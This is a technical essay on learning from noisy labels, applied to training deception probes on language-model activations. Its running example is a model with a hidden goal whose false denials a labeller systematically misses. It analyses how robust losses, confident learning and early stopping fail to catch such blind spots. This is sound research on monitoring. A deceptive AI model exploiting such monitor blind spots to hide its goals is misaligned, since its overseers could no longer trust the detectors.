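Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found that it is enough for the losses on the two labels to add up to a constant:

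$$\ell(f,0) + \ell(f,1) = C$$

for every output $f$ of the detector. Researchers call such a loss symmetric. Absolute error is an example: it charges $1-p$ if the label is "deceptive" and $p$ if it is "honest", which always sum to 1. The logistic loss is not symmetric, since its two costs sum to 1.39 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.41 at $p = 0.9$.

Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the chance that a response $x$ with true label $y$ gets the wrong label. Averaged over the labelling errors, the loss on that response is

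$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(f,y) + \rho\,\ell(f,1-y) = (1-\rho)\,\ell(f,y) + \rho\,\big(C - \ell(f,y)\big) = (1-2\rho)\,\ell(f,y) + \rho\, C$$

The average over all responses, called the noisy risk, is therefore

$$\tilde{R}(f) = E\big[(1-2\rho(x,y))\;\ell(f(x),y)\big] + C\,E[\rho(x,y)]$$

The last term does not depend on the detector, so it does not affect training. The remaining term is the loss on the true labels, with each response weighted by $1-2\rho$.

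| | Chance of a wrong label | Weight on the true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest responses, both datasets | 0 | 1 |
| All deceptions, dataset A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Visible deceptions, dataset B | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden deceptions, dataset B | 1 | −1 |

The errors in dataset A halve each deception's weight in the noisy risk, but training still lowers that risk by classifying deceptions correctly. The hidden deceptions in dataset B have negative weight, so training lowers the risk by misclassifying them.

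Under absolute error, a detector that classifies all 10,000 transcripts correctly has a total loss of 500 on either dataset, 1 for each wrong label. In dataset A, a detector can't avoid this loss without memorising individual transcripts, because nothing distinguishes the deceptions the labeller missed from those the labeller caught. In dataset B, a detector can reach zero loss by copying the labeller.

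To copy the labeller, the detector must tell hidden deceptions from visible ones. The weights of all deceptions in dataset B add up to $1{,}500 - 500 = 1{,}000$, which is positive, so a probe that has to give them all the same score does best by flagging them all. A less flexible detector could therefore be better here than a more flexible one, if its limits happen to prevent it from separating the two kinds.

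### What the tolerance theorems require

In these theorems, a loss is noise-tolerant if minimising the noisy risk gives a classifier that is as accurate on the true labels as one trained on them. For symmetric errors, the 2014 theorem of Ghosh and colleagues requires the loss to be symmetric, with a positive constant $C$, and the chance of a wrong label to be below one half for every $x$. The noisy risk is then the true risk multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both.

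If the chance of error varies with $x$, the theorem also requires that the best classifier in the family being trained has a true risk of exactly zero. Such a classifier has zero loss on every response, so no other classifier can have a lower weighted loss as long as every weight is positive. The argument fails if even one group of responses has a negative weight, because another classifier can then have a negative weighted loss on that group.

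When the best true risk is a small number $\epsilon$ instead of zero, Ghosh and colleagues show that the classifier trained on noisy labels has a true risk of at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\rho_{\max}}$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest error rate anywhere. This is $5\epsilon$ at a maximum rate of 40% and $50\epsilon$ at 49%, and at one half there is no bound left. The average error rate does not appear in it. In dataset B the average is only 5%, but the maximum is 1.

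Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to $k$ classes. Their theorem for class-dependent errors requires that the loss be symmetric and lie between 0 and $C/(k-1)$ for every class, that the lowest possible true risk be zero, and that examples of each true class be more likely to get the correct label than any particular wrong one. With two classes, the last condition means that $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ must each be below one half, as they are in Dataset A.

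The zero-risk condition matters even for dataset A. Suppose a borderline response has a 60% chance of being deceptive. With absolute error, the total weight is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ for "deceptive" and 0.4 for "honest", so the detector learns to answer "honest". Ghosh and colleagues (2014) fix this by multiplying the loss on "honest" labels by a factor that depends on the two error rates. For dataset A the factor is 0.6, which is the ratio of 0.375 to 0.625 above. When the true classes overlap, a symmetric loss alone does not remove the need to know the error rates.

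In their 2017 experiments, Ghosh and colleagues gave 60% of the handwritten digits random wrong labels. A network trained with cross-entropy loss, the many-class form of the logistic loss, reached 58.9% accuracy, and one trained with absolute error reached 98.0%. On film reviews with 30% of labels flipped, the figures were 64.7% and 73.5%, down from about 88% without errors. For class-dependent errors, they chose rates that satisfied their theorem, so none of these experiments tests a blind spot.

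Absolute error is also hard to train with. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) tested it on correctly labelled images from 100 classes. Its accuracy reached at most 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy exceeded that after seven passes.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise. Let $p_{\tilde{y}}$ be the probability that the detector gives to the observed label, so that it is $p$ for "deceptive" and $1-p$ for "honest". Their generalised cross-entropy is

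$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p_{\tilde{y}}^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

The loss $\ell_q$ is absolute error at $q = 1$ and becomes cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0. Its gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the detector in training, is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_{\tilde{y}}^{\,q}$. The loss resists labelling errors because this factor reduces the influence of labels to which the detector gives a low probability.

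For a logistic probe, the pull of an example on its own score $w \cdot h + b$ is $1-p_{\tilde{y}}$ under cross-entropy and $p_{\tilde{y}}^{\,q}(1-p_{\tilde{y}})$ under the generalised loss. With $q = 0.7$, a value that Zhang and Sabuncu use, the sizes are:

| Probability given to the observed label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
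| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to examples whose labels most contradict the detector. This helps training if those labels are right and harms it if they are wrong. A truncated version of the loss excludes every example whose label the detector gives a probability below a threshold, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5. Training then alternates between updating the model and choosing which examples to exclude.

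Whether this helps with hidden deceptions depends on how the probe scores them early in training. Suppose hidden and visible deceptions share a feature in the activations that honest responses lack. Dataset B has three visible deceptions for every hidden one, so the probe could learn the feature from the visible ones and give a hidden deception a score of 0.9. The wrong label "honest" then has a probability of 0.1, and its pull drops from 0.90 to 0.18, or to zero under truncation. In this case the loss reduces the influence of the blind spot's wrong labels as it would for random errors, and the detector may become more accurate than its labeller.

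Now suppose false denials look like honest responses in the activations, or have a distinctive feature of their own that the probe learns early. If the probe gives a false denial a deception score of 0.1, its wrong label, "honest", has a predicted probability of 0.9. Because the label matches the probe's prediction, nothing marks it as suspect, and the loss hardly changes the example's influence.

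When a blind spot is partial, the loss can even suppress the correct labels. Suppose the labeller catches 30% of deceptions about goals, and the probe can recognise this kind of deception but can't predict which ones the labeller will catch. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.30. Generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ is lowest at about 0.06, because it gives less weight to labels the probe scores as unlikely, and here those are the correct ones. Truncation at 0.5 would drop the correct labels and keep the wrong ones. A flagging threshold low enough to catch these deceptions under ordinary cross-entropy could then miss them.

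*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses the favourable case theoretically, using a small network trained on examples that each combine a signal shared across their class with noise specific to that example. If fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong, the network first learns the shared signal, and at that stage it puts mislabelled examples in their true class. Later it memorises the wrong labels and gets worse on new data. This result supports stopping training early, but it assumes that nothing in an example predicts whether its label is wrong. In dataset B, whether a response is a denial does predict this. A detector can learn that pattern without memorising individual wrong labels, and more training data would make the pattern clearer.

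More recent losses still depend on clean labels being dominant. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, state that symmetric losses and the broader class of asymmetric losses tolerate noise under this condition. They also show that generalised cross-entropy and a leading asymmetric loss improve quickly on noisy image labels, then level off or get worse in several settings as the network fits the errors. One part of their remedy compares the probability of the observed class with that of each other class in turn, since wrong labels from different classes may share features. A deception detector with only the classes "honest" and "deceptive" has just one comparison to make, so it would gain little from this part.

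*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making losses symmetric and reports promising results on natural errors, but it builds on a guarantee for uniform errors. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives a proof for instance-dependent errors that requires a bounded loss, zero loss on the clean data, and error rates low enough that the correct label remains the more likely one. A blind spot violates the last condition by definition.

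### Modelling errors that depend on the transcript

If error rates vary between transcripts, one might try to model the variation. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 62 methods and found that most dealt only with errors that don't depend on the instance, because errors that do are much harder to model. Methods that allow such errors need some other assumption to limit what the errors can look like.

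Menon and colleagues require $\rho_0(x) + \rho_1(x) < 1$ everywhere. Their strongest result on classification also assumes that the two noise rates are equal at each $x$ and below one half. Under these assumptions, any training method that approaches the best classifier for the observed labels also approaches the best one for the true labels, even if the rates are unknown.

This holds only for a cut-off of one half. If a team wants to flag every response with more than a 20% chance of being deceptive, the right cut-off on $\tilde{\eta}$ is 0.20 where the labels are clean and 0.38 where 30% of them are wrong. The team would therefore need to know the error rate for each response.

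Menon and colleagues also prove a result about ranking, which is what AUROC measures. It mainly assumes that label errors are most common on borderline cases and rarer as the true class becomes clearer. With a condition on the difference between the two error rates, this ensures that a higher $\eta$ always means a higher $\tilde{\eta}$, so the best ranking for the noisy labels is also the best for the truth. They also show that a known algorithm can learn efficiently from the noisy labels if the chance of deception rises steadily with some linear score, as a logistic probe assumes.

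Menon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for human annotation, since people make more mistakes on harder cases. It is much less reasonable for deception probes, because the labeller and the probe use different evidence. A false denial of a hidden goal may be impossible to judge from the text but obvious from the activations. In dataset B the true class of a hidden deception is certain given $x$, so the assumption implies that labellers have their lowest error rate on these cases, when the actual rate is 1. The assumption is most likely to fail when the text is not enough to judge by, which is exactly when researchers want probes.

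Another approach gives each training example its own error parameter. Zhang and Sugiyama (2021), in *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding*, use a single number $c$ between 0 and 1, which the method learns along with the classifier. In one version, the predicted chance of the label "deceptive" is

$$c\,p + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

At $c = 1$ the model's probability for each label equals its own prediction, and at $c = 0$ it is one half. No value of $c$ can move the prediction across one half. Zhang and Sugiyama impose this limit deliberately, arguing that if the error model could reverse a confident prediction, the classifier's output could be arbitrary and the labels would carry no information about the truth.

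That restriction means the method cannot represent blind spots. If the classifier correctly scores a hidden deception at 1, the predicted probability of the label "deceptive" is at least one half, while the actual frequency is 0. With a correct classifier, the best the method can do is set $c$ to 0, which treats the label as a coin toss. Training instead favours a classifier that scores the response at 0, with $c$ set to 1, because that fits the data perfectly.

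Bounded-noise methods assume an upper limit on the error rates, but a limit high enough to allow for a blind spot is too high to determine the true label. Part-dependent methods, which Zhang and Sugiyama describe as based on domain-specific knowledge, calculate an example's error rates from the rates of its parts. They could describe dataset B by assigning a miss rate of 1 to the part of a transcript that contains a denial. But the method would have to learn that rate from labels that are all "honest", and those labels fit equally well with a miss rate of zero and no false denials in the data.

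## Confident learning and other ways to find wrong labels

A team can look for the wrong labels and remove or correct them before training the final detector, instead of changing the loss. Most methods train a model on the suspect labels, then flag the labels that contradict its predictions. Under ideal conditions, this finds all 500 missed deceptions in dataset A and none of those in dataset B.

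### Confident learning step by step

Confident learning is a widely used method for finding wrong labels. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) assembled it from older ideas, and they released it as the software package cleanlab. A team using it first splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and predicts the labels in the fourth. The team repeats this until every transcript has an out-of-sample prediction, which comes from a model that never saw that transcript's label and so can't get it right just by memorising it.

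The next step sets a threshold for each class. Write $\hat{p}_j(x)$ for the predicted chance that $x$ has the label $j$. The threshold is the average of that prediction over the $n_j$ examples that do have the label $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde{y}_i = j} \hat{p}_j(x_i)$$

If the model is generally more confident about one class than another, that class gets a higher threshold.

An example counts as confidently $j$ if $\hat{p}_j(x) \ge t_j$. If it passes both thresholds, it is assigned to the class with the higher predicted probability, and if it passes neither, it is not counted. The counts form a table with observed labels as rows and confident classes as columns. Any example whose observed label differs from its confident class is a suspected error. The default version removes these examples and trains on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many examples. Other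 versions use the table only to estimate how many labels are wrong, then remove that many examples, choosing those with the least plausible labels.

Suppose the activations determine whether each response is deceptive and the model has learned the label frequencies exactly. In dataset A, every deception then gets a 0.75 chance of the label "deceptive" and every honest response gets 0, so the threshold for "deceptive" is 0.75. Of the 8,500 transcripts labelled honest, the 8,000 honest responses have a predicted chance of "honest" of 1 and the 500 missed deceptions have 0.25, so the threshold for "honest" is $(8{,}000 + 125)/8{,}500 \approx 0.956$. The missed deceptions reach the threshold for "deceptive" and fall far below the one for "honest", so confident learning flags all 500 of them and no honest responses.

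In dataset B, the model predicts every label correctly, including the wrong ones. Both thresholds are 1, and every hidden deception is confidently honest.

| Observed label | A: confidently honest | A: confidently deceptive | B: confidently honest | B: confidently deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8,000 | 500 | 8,500 | 0 |
| Deceptive | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The table for dataset B matches the one a perfect labeller would produce for a dataset with 8,500 honest and 1,500 deceptive responses.

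The perfect result on dataset A is fragile because the missed deceptions only just reach the threshold. Real predictions would scatter around 0.75, so about half of the missed deceptions would fall below it. A simpler rule, which flags every label with a lower predicted probability than the alternative, would still find all 500.

But the simpler rule can do damage when a blind spot is partial. Suppose the labeller correctly labels a random 150 of the 500 false denials and all the other deceptions. The model gives every false denial a 0.3 chance of the label "deceptive", so the rule flags the 150 correct labels and keeps the 350 wrong ones. Confident learning leaves all 500 labels as they are, because no false denial reaches either of its thresholds, 0.936 and 0.987.

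### Conditions and failures

Confident learning assumes class-dependent errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that it finds exactly the wrong labels if the predictions are "ideal" and, with two classes, both error rates are below one half. Dataset B meets the condition on error rates because its average rates are the same as dataset A's. Ideal predictions would give every deception the average label frequency of its class, 0.75, but an accurate model of dataset B's labels predicts 1 for visible deceptions and 0 for hidden ones. A cruder model that could not distinguish the two kinds would predict 0.75 for both, and confident learning would then flag all 500 hidden deceptions.

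Some evidence suggests that stronger models learn more of the labellers' errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) tested 34 networks on mislabelled photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, for which people had agreed on corrected labels. ResNet-18, a small network, gave the corrected label for 82% of them and the original wrong label for 7%. For the much larger NASNet, the figures were 66% and 20%. Some of this gap may arise because the photographs were flagged using predictions from a relative of ResNet-18.

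A second theorem allows imperfect predictions, provided that no error moves a prediction across a threshold. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller describe two ways this condition can fail. The predicted chance of the true class may be too low, so that the method overlooks a wrong label, or the predicted chance of another class may be too high, so that it flags a correct one. They found that the method had flagged correct labels on a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and on a view of a runway from a cockpit. The 2019 paper reports a similar problem with sarcastic product reviews, which its simple text model treated as literal. Hidden deceptions in dataset B are an extreme case of the first failure.

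The method works well on the errors it was designed for. In one of the 2019 experiments, the researchers mislabelled 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The wrong labels depended only on the true class. Confident learning found 91% of the mislabelled images, and 78% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. Removing the flagged images raised a network's accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%.

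Natural errors are harder to find. Across ten standard datasets, paid workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. *Wake Vision* (2024) reports that only 12–16% of the flags were real errors in the dataset of the same name, which is for small vision systems. For blind spots, the errors that the method fails to flag are more relevant. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had experts examine 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, and found label problems in 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since far more photographs were unflagged, this raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%, so most of the problems were among labels that the method had passed. More than half of these missed problems were photographs that showed two of the classes at once, and only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs had one clear replacement label.

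*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, describes a failure much closer to dataset B's. Nobody had specified the boundaries between some document categories, so the same errors recurred in the training, validation and test data. Models learned the mistaken convention and assigned high confidence to the wrong labels. The audit concludes that only human review can establish the error rate in such a dataset.

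But many human errors are easy to find. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on versions of CIFAR-10, some with real annotators' errors and others with random errors. The method ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one with a probability between 0.967 and 0.998. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, where annotators got 41.3% of the labels wrong, the probability was 0.925, and the method estimated the error rate at 34.7%. These results would have been much worse if most of the annotators' errors had fallen in blind spots.

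### Small losses and early stopping

Other methods rely on networks learning shared patterns before they memorise randomly mislabelled examples. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the resulting small-loss hypothesis, that examples whose loss stays small probably have the right label. A team can train mainly on those examples, or stop training before the network memorises the rest.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, combined the two by stopping training early, then resuming it with a growing set of examples whose labels were almost certainly right. On four image datasets, this lowered test error by 0.4 to 8.2 percentage points compared with the leading methods of the time. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* accompanies its theory with experiments on CIFAR-10. As expected, training accuracy on the mislabelled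 images first fell, then rose to 100% as the network memorised their wrong labels.

*LiLAW* (2025) states the usual condition for such methods. With two classes, this again means that most labels in each class must be right. Dataset B meets this condition for deceptions as a whole, but not for the false denials among them.

Suppose false denials have their own feature in the activations and also share an equally strong feature with all other deceptions. At the start of training the probe gives every response a score of 0.5, so each label pulls the score towards itself with a strength of 0.5. In dataset A, where the errors are random, about 375 false denials pull the weight on their own feature towards "deceptive" and about 125 pull it towards "honest", leaving a net pull of 125 towards "deceptive". In dataset B, where the errors come from a blind spot, all 500 pull it towards "honest", for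 a total pull of 250.

The shared feature has the opposite effect. In both datasets, 1,500 labels pull its weight towards "deceptive" and 500 towards "honest", for a net pull of 500 towards "deceptive". A false denial in dataset B has both features, so at first its score rises relative to that of an honest response, by an amount proportional to $500 - 250 = 250$. If training stopped at that point, the detector would rank hidden deceptions above honest responses. Later, the visible deceptions reach high scores and pull less, and the detector learns to treat false denials as honest, as it would from the start without the shared feature.

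So early stopping could help with a blind spot, but the team would need to know when to stop. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends stopping when accuracy on held-out noisy labels begins to fall. This works for random errors because memorising them does not help the detector predict new labels. In dataset B, a detector that flags every deception agrees with 95% of the held-out labels, and one that has learned the blind spot agrees with 100%. Accuracy keeps rising, so this rule would let training continue until the detector had learned the errors.

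Tests of stopping rules have mostly used random errors. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) studied only class-dependent errors, and warns that instance-dependent errors may contain patterns a network can learn. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tested selecting clean examples by their loss when 40% of the labels had instance-dependent errors. The selection's combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.49 after 10 passes through the data to 0.29 after 60.

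### Landed aeroplanes and mislabelled whales

In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when errors dominate one kind of example within a class, which they define as the most common label for that kind being wrong. With two classes, this matches the definition of a blind spot, except that it uses label counts from a dataset instead of probabilities.

In their first experiment, they relabelled every landed aeroplane in CIFAR-10 as a car, which changed only 2.7% of all the labels. They trained a network for 100 passes through the data and checked after each pass how many of the mislabelled pictures a standard selection rule would accept as correctly labelled. Early stopping could separate wrong labels from right ones when the errors were random, but not when the landed aeroplanes were mislabelled, because the network learned those wrong labels early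 in training.

They then built a larger test, CIFAR20-SDN, from 20 classes that each contain five subclasses. They moved labels from one subclass of each class into another class, for example labelling whales as fish instead of aquatic mammals. An overall error rate of 12% meant mislabelling 60% of each chosen subclass, and 20% meant mislabelling all of it. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures.

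| | 12% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.4 | 65.2 |
| Best earlier method | 72.6 | 67.0 |
| NoiseCluster, their new method | 80.2 | 72.7 |

Several of the earlier methods did worse than ordinary training. Methods that also treated some examples as unlabelled did better, but at the 20% error rate the best reached 71.7%, compared with 73.5% for NoiseCluster when it did the same.

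The network seems to have learned the wrong labels while doing about as well as before on the correctly labelled subclasses. It scored 85.2% when trained on correct labels and 68.5% when trained with the 20% errors. Losing only the one mislabelled subclass in five would have given about 68.1%. Bai and colleagues then kept all the layers trained on wrong labels except the last, which they retrained on correct labels. Accuracy rose to 81.7%, higher than the same procedure gave after random errors at the same rate. So the network's internal features still distinguished whales from fish, and the last layer had learned to give them the same label.

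NoiseCluster uses those features without needing correct labels. It trains the network well beyond the usual early stopping point, takes the features from the second-to-last layer, and reduces them to two dimensions. Within each labelled class, it looks for dense groups of examples and assumes the largest group is correctly labelled. It gives each smaller group, as a whole, the label of the class whose examples are nearest. Training then continues with the new labels.

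At the 20% error rate, every whale was labelled "fish", so nothing in the labels showed that they were wrong. The correction relied on the assumptions that the largest group is labelled correctly and that a mislabelled group lies nearest to its true class. Whales are a small group among fish, and their features are presumably close to those of dolphins and seals.

Pretraining a network without labels keeps labelling errors out of its features, but the network can still learn wrong labels quickly when it is later trained on them. Bai and colleagues tried two such networks on data with 18% of labels wrong. Both learned the correct labels faster than a network trained from scratch, but they also learned the wrong ones faster, and the network with the better features learned the wrong ones fastest. Good features already group whales together, so the network needs little further training to learn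 that this group is "fish".

Bai and colleagues say that NoiseCluster could struggle when correctly and wrongly labelled examples are close in meaning. Its gain was also smaller on a million clothing photographs with natural errors, where it reached 75.5% against 74.8% for the best earlier method. The errors were easy to recognise. The paper's companion site, *Subclass-dominant label noise (SDN) in real-world datasets*, shows T-shirts for sleeping in labelled as underwear and leather jackets labelled as trench coats.

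*Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* seems to have had little direct follow-up, and a university page lists six citations for it. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) offers some related evidence from a 100-class image dataset in which annotators got 40.2% of the labels wrong. A classifier given only label-free image features could tell wrong labels from right ones with 65% accuracy on its training data, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were spread evenly. This suggests that real errors cluster, but only modestly.

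### Annotators' errors in text

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compares random label errors with errors made by people. One of its datasets consists of tweets in which each word has a grammatical label, such as noun or verb. Experts labelled the tweets and crowd workers later labelled them again, so the researchers could replace expert labels with the workers' mistakes. They varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 20% and trained a language model on each version.

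With random errors, including class-dependent ones, accuracy against the experts' labels stayed high. With the harder kinds of human error, it fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. The paper's explanation is that human errors depend on the text, so a model can learn them as rules. Human errors were also harder to find, because the model's loss on them overlapped much more with its loss on correct labels.

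One way to find wrong labels is to rank held-out examples by their loss and check those with the highest loss. In one test, 5% of the labels were individual workers' mistakes, and checking as many top-ranked examples as there were errors found about 66% of them. In a second test, 20% of the labels were errors that remained after a majority vote of the crowd. The same procedure found only 48% of these, although a random check would have found 20%, compared with 5% in the first test. Confident learning with a simpler model found 36% of the errors in the first test and 44% in the second.

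Shared errors were harder to find, but about half were still detectable. Any blind spot the crowd had for some grammatical pattern did not account for most of the errors. When the researchers rechecked confident learning's flags on film reviews, with stricter controls against careless workers, the share that people confirmed fell from 55% to 41%. This suggests that the checkers' errors had inflated the earlier figure.

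### Annotators' errors in hallucination labels

Hallucination detection is closer to deception detection, because the labeller also has to judge a language model's answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers from three language models to questions with reference documents. An answer counts as a hallucination if the documents contradict it or don't support it. People labelled each answer several times, and the majority label served as the clean label.

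The researchers then made four noisy versions of the training labels. In one, they flipped 15% of the labels at random. In two others, they replaced 15% with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, taken either from a few chosen annotators or at random from all of them. The fourth used an AI judge's verdicts, about 25% of which were wrong. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on each version and tested it on clean labels. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall.

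| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 15% random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |
| 15% from a few dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| 15% from dissenting labels at random | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| AI judge | 0.643 | 0.701 |

Random flips did slightly more damage than annotators' errors by F1. They should have done clearly less if annotators' errors were usually much more harmful. Random flips did do less damage by accuracy, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers chose the detector's threshold to maximise F1. They see no significant difference between the kinds of error in training, although they claim in their introduction that errors which depend on the example hinder detection significantly.

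This result counts against any general claim that real labelling errors are worse than random ones. It does not show what a blind spot would do, because the study does not report how often annotators missed particular kinds of hallucination. With 15% of labels wrong overall, most labels could still have been correct for every recognisable kind. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest, in discussing noisy test labels, that annotators' errors fall mostly on hard, borderline cases. Menon and colleagues proved that errors of roughly this kind can leave the best ranking unchanged.

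The AI judge is the more surprising case, since its labels had the most errors but did no more harm than the others. However, the best F1 with clean labels was only 0.663, so the detector had limited accuracy to lose. Ordinary text classification also provides contrary evidence. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dawei Zhu and colleagues in which the language model BERT withstood random errors but was vulnerable to errors from automatic labelling rules, and noise-handling methods sometimes made it perform worse.

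### From images to deception

Bai and colleagues found that a model quickly learns a wrong label if a recognisable group of examples shares it. Of their results, this is the most likely to apply to deception, because the arithmetic of training is the same for photographs and transcripts. Deception probes also use the activations of a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so they resemble the pretrained networks that learned the wrong labels fastest. If false denials form a distinct group in the activations, a probe may need very few examples to learn to label them honest, as the labeller does.

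NoiseCluster's correction is much less certain to work. The hidden deceptions among the 8,500 transcripts labelled honest in dataset B might form a small group close to the visible ones, in which case the method would relabel them correctly. But activations also reflect topic and style, so false denials might be closest to honest denials, and a group of honest stories might be close to deceptive ones. None of these studies tested whether hidden deceptions group with visible ones, and the answer could differ between models.

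Work on probes similarly suggests that useful features can survive bad training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes to detect truth using only cases where the true answer was also the one the model was supposed to give. When the two differed in deceptive cases, the probes' AUROC was close to zero. Probes trained on a mixture of cases reached 1.000 at the final layer, so the information had been present in the activations. The first probes' training labels were correct but fit two possible rules, one based on truth and the other on the expected answer, so the study supports the general point but does not test labelling errors.

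Deception may have one advantage over images, because a probe can use evidence that the labeller never sees. If a hidden deception gets a high score because it shares a feature with visible ones, a cleaning method would flag its "honest" label. A person usually then reviews the flag. If that person is the original labeller, or has the same blind spot, they will probably confirm the wrong label, and the team will record a correct flag as a false alarm.

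## Why labels alone cannot reveal a blind spot

Rate correction, robust losses and label cleaning each failed on dataset B in a different way, but all three use the same transcripts, activations and labeller verdicts. These data fit two incompatible accounts of the 500 denials, so no method that uses them alone can determine which is true.

### Two worlds with the same data

In the false-denial world, the model has a hidden goal, the 500 denials are lies, and the labeller is wrong about all of them. In the true-denial world, the model has no such goal, the denials are honest, and the labeller is right about everything. The other 9,500 transcripts are the same in both. The argument needs three premises:

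1. Both worlds are possible as far as the team knows. Nothing it has assumed about the model or the labeller excludes either.
2. The data have the same distribution in both. The transcripts and activations are identical, and the denials always get the label "honest". In the false-denial world this is because $\eta = 1$ and $\rho_1 = 1$ there, and in the true-denial world because $\eta = 0$ and $\rho_0 = 0$.
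3. The training method uses only these data, plus perhaps some random numbers.

By the last two premises, the method returns the same detector in both worlds, or the same mixture of detectors if it involves chance. Let $q$ be the probability that this detector flags one of the denials. On average, it makes $500(1-q)$ errors on them if they are false and $500q$ if they are true. The two numbers add up to 500, so at least one of them is 250 or more.

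| Verdict on the 500 denials | Errors if they are false | Errors if they are true |
|---|---|---|
| Flag none, as the labeller does | 500 | 0 |
| Flag all | 0 | 500 |
| Toss a coin for each | 250 | 250 |

More data from the same labeller would not help, because the extra transcripts and labels would also look the same in both worlds. A better loss function or a larger network would not help either.

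This rules out a guarantee of success, but a detector can still succeed. A probe too simple to tell the denials from visible deceptions would flag both. That would be correct in the false-denial world, but in the true-denial world it would mislabel 500 honest responses as deceptive. Similarly, NoiseCluster's relabelling of the whales would have made their labels wrong if the original labels had been correct.

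Partial knowledge can rule out one of the worlds without identifying the blind spot. If an audit shows that the labeller misses 25% of deceptions, the true-denial world is impossible, because the labeller misses nothing there. But the missed deceptions could still be some other 500 of the 8,500 transcripts marked honest, such as those with false statements about tax.

Dataset A's labels also have two possible explanations. Its clear deceptions are labelled "deceptive" 75% of the time, either because the labeller misses a random quarter of them or because the labeller is perfect and only 75% of responses of this kind are deceptive. Here the ambiguity doesn't harm a yes-or-no detector, because "deceptive" is the best verdict in both cases.

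### The worst case in numbers

Without some limit on the labeller's errors, the argument would prove too much, since the labeller might be wrong about all 10,000 transcripts. Zhu and colleagues set a limit using relative signal strength, their measure of how much the observed label reveals about the true one. They consider every problem in which this measure is above some positive level $\kappa$ for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. They then ask how much more often a classifier trained on $n$ noisy examples errs than the best possible classifier. For $K$ classes, they prove that the expected excess error of any learning method, on the problem that suits it worst, is at least

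$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon \;+\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The $\Omega$ term stands for some constant multiple of $1/(\kappa\sqrt{n})$, which vanishes as the data grow. The other term doesn't depend on $n$.

The proof puts all the weak-signal cases at a single point, where the observed label is always the same, and draws the true class there at random from the $K$ possibilities. The observed label then carries no information about the true class, so any method is wrong there with probability $(K-1)/K$. With two classes, this is the same argument as the one about the denials, and for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the bound is 2.5%, or 250 of the 10,000 transcripts. In the false-denial world, those 250 would be one in eight of all deceptions.

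Surprisingly, a method that ignores labelling errors altogether comes close to this limit. Zhu and colleagues show that for any classifier,

$$\text{excess true error} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\big(\text{excess error in predicting the observed label}\big)$$

Ordinary training on the noisy labels shrinks the last term as the dataset grows, if the classifier is flexible enough to represent the best predictor of those labels. That leaves $\varepsilon$, which is 5% here, twice the lower bound.

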